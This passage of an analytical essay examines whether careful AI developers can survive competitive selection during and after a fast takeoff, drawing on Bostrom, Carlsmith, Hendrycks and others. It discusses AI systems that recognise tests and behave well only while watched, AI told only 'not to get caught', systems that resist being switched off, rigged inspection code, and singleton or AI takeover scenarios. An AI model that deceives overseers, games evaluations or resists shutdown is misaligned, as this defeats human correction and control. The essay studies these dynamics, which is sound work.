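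A month's delay also sets a developer back further in a fast takeoff. If capability grows a thousandfold in one year, a rival's capability grows 1.8-fold while a developer pauses for a month. If the same growth takes ten years, the rival gains only 6 percent in that month. Each month of lead therefore matters more in a fast takeoff, both for safety research and for staying ahead, but developers will probably have fewer months of lead. The record on Epoch's index has recently passed from one company to another about every four months, so a twelve-month lead looks optimistic even at the current pace.

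Anthropic has dropped its unilateral commitment to pause, and its remaining promises suggest that it finds delay the hardest safety cost to commit to. In the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the plans that don't depend on rivals are mainly work that takes money and staff. For example, Anthropic plans to keep records of all critical AI development and have AI search them for security threats and signs of misbehavior. It commits to its stricter recommendations for the whole industry only where it can be confident that other relevant developers are following them too. It has still accepted delays in practice, as it did with Mythos.

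## Whether selection ends with the transition or resumes after it

A developer that keeps testing its models throughout a fast transition still has to compete in the economy that follows, and if competition continues at the same pace, the short transition only delays its decline. By the odds rule, a developer that starts with half the market and loses 3 percent in relative growth every quarter finishes a one-year transition with 47 percent. At that pace, its share drops to 21 percent after ten more years and to about one part in 220,000 after a hundred.

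Selection may even become stronger after the transition. Assadi points out in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that rapid technological change protects uncompetitive practices, because the most competitive practice at one level of technology has no time to displace the others before the technology changes and something else works better. If technology eventually stops improving, the most competitive practices will have time to spread. The rise of farming shows that selection can override people's preferences. Farming feeds more people from the same land than hunting and gathering, so farmers tended to win fights over territory, even though early farmers were more malnourished and diseased. Over thousands of years they replaced nearly all hunter-gatherers, which Assadi thinks most people would not have chosen.

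By then, making AI safe may take very little extra effort, if Cotton-Barratt is right that the safety tax falls once AI is strongly superintelligent. But the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*, distinguishes the difficulty of giving AI good goals from the disadvantages of the goals themselves. An AI that reliably refuses to lie or steal could still lose to one willing to do both.

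Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, distinguishes two ways a group can lose to competitors. They may take everything it owns, so that it dies out, or they may grow so much that its share of the world's wealth shrinks towards zero even though it keeps all it has. Bostrom considers both disastrous, the second because the competitors still use up resources that could have supported better lives. A developer that only wanted to keep its own staff and customers safe would find the second much easier to accept.

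How far the careful developer's share falls depends on how the transition ends. One actor may dominate and stop the competition, several actors may agree to limit it, or many AI systems may keep competing.

### One actor stops the competition

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can block any threat to its own rule and control matters such as taxation and territory. A dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine could be a singleton, and so could a moral code that people everywhere enforced on each other. A developer with a decisive strategic advantage could set one up. Because a singleton has no outside competitors, it can keep up practices that would ruin a firm with competitors.

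The careful developer's future then depends on who is in charge. If it sets up the singleton itself, or if the rulers share its concerns, having survived market competition has lasting value. If its careless twin takes control, the careful developer's 47 percent market share won't protect it. A faster takeoff gives customers less time to leave a careful developer, but if Bostrom is right that faster takeoffs favour a lone leader, it also makes it more likely that a single winner will decide that developer's future.

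A bad singleton would be hard to correct. When one country adopts a ruinous policy today, people can leave, other countries can overtake it, and reformers can point to better examples abroad. Bostrom notes that a singleton's subjects would have none of these remedies, and that surveillance and mind control might let it suppress internal challenges forever.

Assadi observes that even a world government that lasted a million years would cover only a tiny fraction of the time before the Earth becomes uninhabitable, so permanence is a demanding standard. But AI could make a government more durable than any in history. Human leaders die and their successors often disagree with them, but an AI need not age. Engineers could also store the AI's goals with error-correcting codes and restore an earlier version if the goals drifted.

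### Several actors agree to limit it

A country can keep careless firms from outcompeting careful ones at home. Suppose careful firms' capital grows by 8 percent a year and careless firms' by 10 percent, and each group owns half the total. An annual levy of 1 percent on the careless firms' capital, paid to the careful firms, makes both groups' capital grow at 9 percent, so their shares stay equal.

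The problem is that a rival country with only careless firms still grows at 10 percent. If the two countries start at the same size, the rival is 2.5 times as large after a century and more than 9,000 times as large after a thousand years. This is why Bostrom argues that only a singleton can control evolution in the long run. If a merely local power tries, selection "would simply reemerge at a higher level".

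His conclusion allows for agreements more than it seems to, because he counts a stable alliance of leading powers as a singleton. Assadi treats such agreements as a separate possibility and gives an example from Alanya, a Turkish fishing community. In the 1970s its fishers limited licences and divided the water into numbered spots. They drew lots for their starting spots, moved along one spot each day, and enforced the system themselves.

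A government may not be able to see what a foreign developer is training as easily as a fisher can see a boat in the wrong place. AI could help check compliance if the parties can trust the software. Assadi describes a 2015 contest in which programmers wrote code for a nuclear disarmament inspection. The code had to look legitimate to expert readers while approving objects that were not real warheads. The winning program changed how much data it analysed, so that an object containing very little fissile material could pass.

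Agreement also requires parties that want the race to stop. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about arms races, since both sides would usually rather spend the money on something else. He is more worried about what he calls locusts, agents that value growth and consuming resources for their own sake. A locust gains nothing from a deal to slow down, so the other parties would have to prevent locusts from arising or keep them weak. Carlsmith fears that the necessary control could lead to tyranny or stagnation.

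Hendrycks proposes that AI systems with different goals, together with humans, form a coalition against any system that tries to seize power. He calls this coalition an AI Leviathan. He acknowledges that it fails if one system becomes stronger than all the others combined, or if the AI systems in the coalition turn on humans.

A temporary escape from selection could have permanent effects through bargaining. Bostrom imagines a conflict in which rival coalitions seek allies before anyone knows who will win. If advanced minds can prove that they will never break their commitments, some less competitive agents may join the side that eventually wins in return for a permanent guarantee. A careful developer that still holds 47 percent of the market when such bargaining begins can probably demand more than one that has fallen to 10 percent.

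### Many AI systems go on competing

Hendrycks's main argument is about a world without a dominant AI. He expects many useful systems to spread and improve gradually, and doubts that one will suddenly go from incompetent to expert at everything. His forecast therefore fits a slow takeoff, or a fast one in which several developers keep pace, better than a takeoff with a single winner.

Hendrycks argues that in such a world, AI systems would easily meet Lewontin's three conditions, because companies and armies would adapt them to different jobs, developers would build on earlier versions, and users would copy some systems more than others. He thinks selection could transform the AI population within a year. He expects selection to be most intense if the systems adapt quickly and differ widely, and if companies or countries compete hard.

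In his example, one company tells its AI never to break the law and another tells its AI not to get caught. The second AI has more options, so it will generally do better and spread further. A system that its owner finds inconvenient to switch off will also tend to last longer. A careful developer could therefore keep its customers throughout the transition and later lose them to suppliers of less scrupulous AI.

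Yudkowsky's discussion of tiny self-copying machines in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* suggests a way to prevent selection from resuming. The Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, had proposed encrypting each machine's instructions so that changing a single bit would scramble all of them. If every machine also passes on an exact copy of the original instructions, most assembly mistakes are not inherited, so there is almost no heritable variation for selection to act on.

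Some mistakes might still pass from one machine to the next, but Yudkowsky expects them to make little difference to how fast the machines multiply. He imagines a normal machine that copies itself every 1,000 seconds and a faulty one that needs only 999.99999 seconds. About 266 doublings would turn one machine into as many machines as there are atoms in the visible universe. Over those doublings, the faulty type would gain on the normal type by only about two parts in a million. Further selection would require machines to keep dying and making room for new ones. He suggests that very durable machines might go through less than one more generation between consuming the Earth and the death of the sun.

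AI systems would probably be much less static. A company can shut down one model and give its chips to another within minutes, so a large part of the population could turn over frequently. Companies could also copy systems exactly, but they have less reason to, because customers pay for systems that learn, improve and suit their particular needs. Bostrom accepts that advanced societies could reduce copying errors to negligible levels, but warns that learning and new combinations of mental parts would still produce unexpected characters. Preventing this entirely might require a society to ban experiments and never change.

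Exact copying also doesn't stop the spread of competitive agents that exist from the start. Suppose one AI system in a million cares only about spreading, and this gives it a 1 percent advantage per generation. Such systems would make up half the population after about 1,400 generations. That is less than a day if a generation lasts a minute, but about 1,400 years if it lasts a year. Hendrycks's shortest timescales therefore require chips and money to move between AI systems as quickly as the systems can rewrite themselves.

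Even if some selection remains, a superintelligence might correct its errors so well, and face so little outside pressure, that its goals would not measurably change before the sun burns out. Such correction is plausible for copying errors, which the system can find by comparing each copy with the original. But a system that keeps learning is supposed to change, so comparing it with the original doesn't show which changes are harmful. It might keep its core goals fixed and let only the rest of its mind learn, if a mind can be divided that way.

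The outcome depends on whether checks remove harmful changes faster than selection spreads them. Suppose one copy in a million acquires a harmful change in each generation, and the changed copies multiply 1 percent faster than the others. If checks remove 5 percent of the changed copies per generation, they settle at about 25 per million. If checks remove only 0.5 percent, the changed copies eventually take over.

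Hendrycks gives a reason to expect checks to miss a lot. An agent that can recognise a test may behave well only during it, as Volkswagen's cars did in regulators' emissions tests. As in Harris's model, selection would then reward deception. So a careful population of AI systems could stay careful for a very long time only if inspection methods improved along with the systems.

### Whether good values carry a permanent cost

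Good values might not be a permanent competitive disadvantage if agents that hold them can copy whatever their rivals do. Christiano's *strategy-stealing assumption* is that they can. Carlsmith illustrates it with an AI that wants only to make paperclips and another that wants to make people happy. Both need resources first, so they can behave identically until they have them. Their values affect only what they do with the resources at the end.

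The assumption fails if acting on good values uses up resources while the competition is still going on. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, digital copies of human minds save effort by handing over more and more of their thinking to specialised software. Those that prefer to think for themselves are less efficient and gradually lose ground. Eventually the economy might contain no conscious minds. In another scenario, much like the bleak future that Kokotajlo considered, the workers remain conscious but have no leisure.

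Better technology wouldn't necessarily reduce these burdens. A mind that spends a tenth of its time on leisure gives up about a tenth of its output, however fast it runs. Other burdens shrink as the economy grows. If protecting biological humans takes 1 percent of output today and output grows a thousandfold, the same protection takes 0.001 percent. Carlsmith lists several burdens that might or might not shrink, such as the effort of preventing one's values from drifting and the time a cautious agent spends on reflection.

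The longest competition these writers consider is a race to settle other stars. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) explains why the wasteful colonists in Bostrom's reply to Yudkowsky would come to dominate the frontier. If nobody can enforce property rights over unclaimed star systems, only colonists who travel at the highest average speed they can sustain will tend to stay near the front. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson 2008), the mix of personalities that prevails depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

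A patient civilisation might avoid most of the disadvantage by racing as hard as anyone and enjoying its resources later. Assadi describes this strategy for groups that expect to become safe from attack eventually. The civilisation's spacecraft would need to carry instructions about what to do after the race. If these instructions slowed the spacecraft by one part in a trillion, they would be only a hundredth of a light-year behind after travelling 10 billion light-years.

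Patience could be a greater disadvantage against locusts, which Carlsmith imagines burning up a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1 percent faster. A civilisation that refused to do the same would be 100 million light-years behind after the same journey. But the race cannot go on forever, because the expansion of the universe puts distant galaxies out of reach. In tens of billions of years, this expansion will also cut groups of galaxies off from each other, which would protect whoever already lives in them.

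Until then, much depends on whether settlers can defend what they have. One commenter on Carlsmith's talk estimated an 80 percent chance, roughly, that whoever reached resources first could defend them with little effort, and put the expected loss from leaving locusts unchecked at about 20 percent of the future's value. The commenter also gave a 40 percent chance that advanced agents could trigger vacuum decay, a physical chain reaction that would destroy everything it reached. These are guesses about physics and warfare that nobody can test yet. Carlsmith concludes that the best futures would probably require limits on locusts, despite the dangers of imposing them.

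### When the escape lasts

A fast takeoff may leave rivals too little time to outcompete a careful developer. This benefit lasts if, soon after the transition, rivals can no longer gain a growing share of the world's resources by being careless. A singleton or an agreement could make the benefit last, provided that it protects the careful developer or what the developer cares about. Reliable defence that takes few resources could protect what the developer already has, but not its share of resources that are still unclaimed.

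The benefit can also last under open competition if the handicap fades quickly enough. Suppose carefulness reduces a developer's relative growth by 10 percent in the first year after the transition, and this reduction halves every year. A careful developer that starts with half the market then levels off at about 45 percent.

A careful developer that avoids being outcompeted during the transition will still be outcompeted later if independent rivals remain, nothing restrains them, and carefulness keeps slowing its growth even slightly. If it loses 0.1 percent a year relative to its rivals, its share takes about 2,200 years to fall from 50 to 10 percent. If AI buyers and investors move resources so quickly that it loses 0.1 percent a day, the same fall takes six years. The developer may stop being careful even sooner because, as Bostrom points out, those who expect to lose a competition may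 give up what they value before anyone overtakes them.
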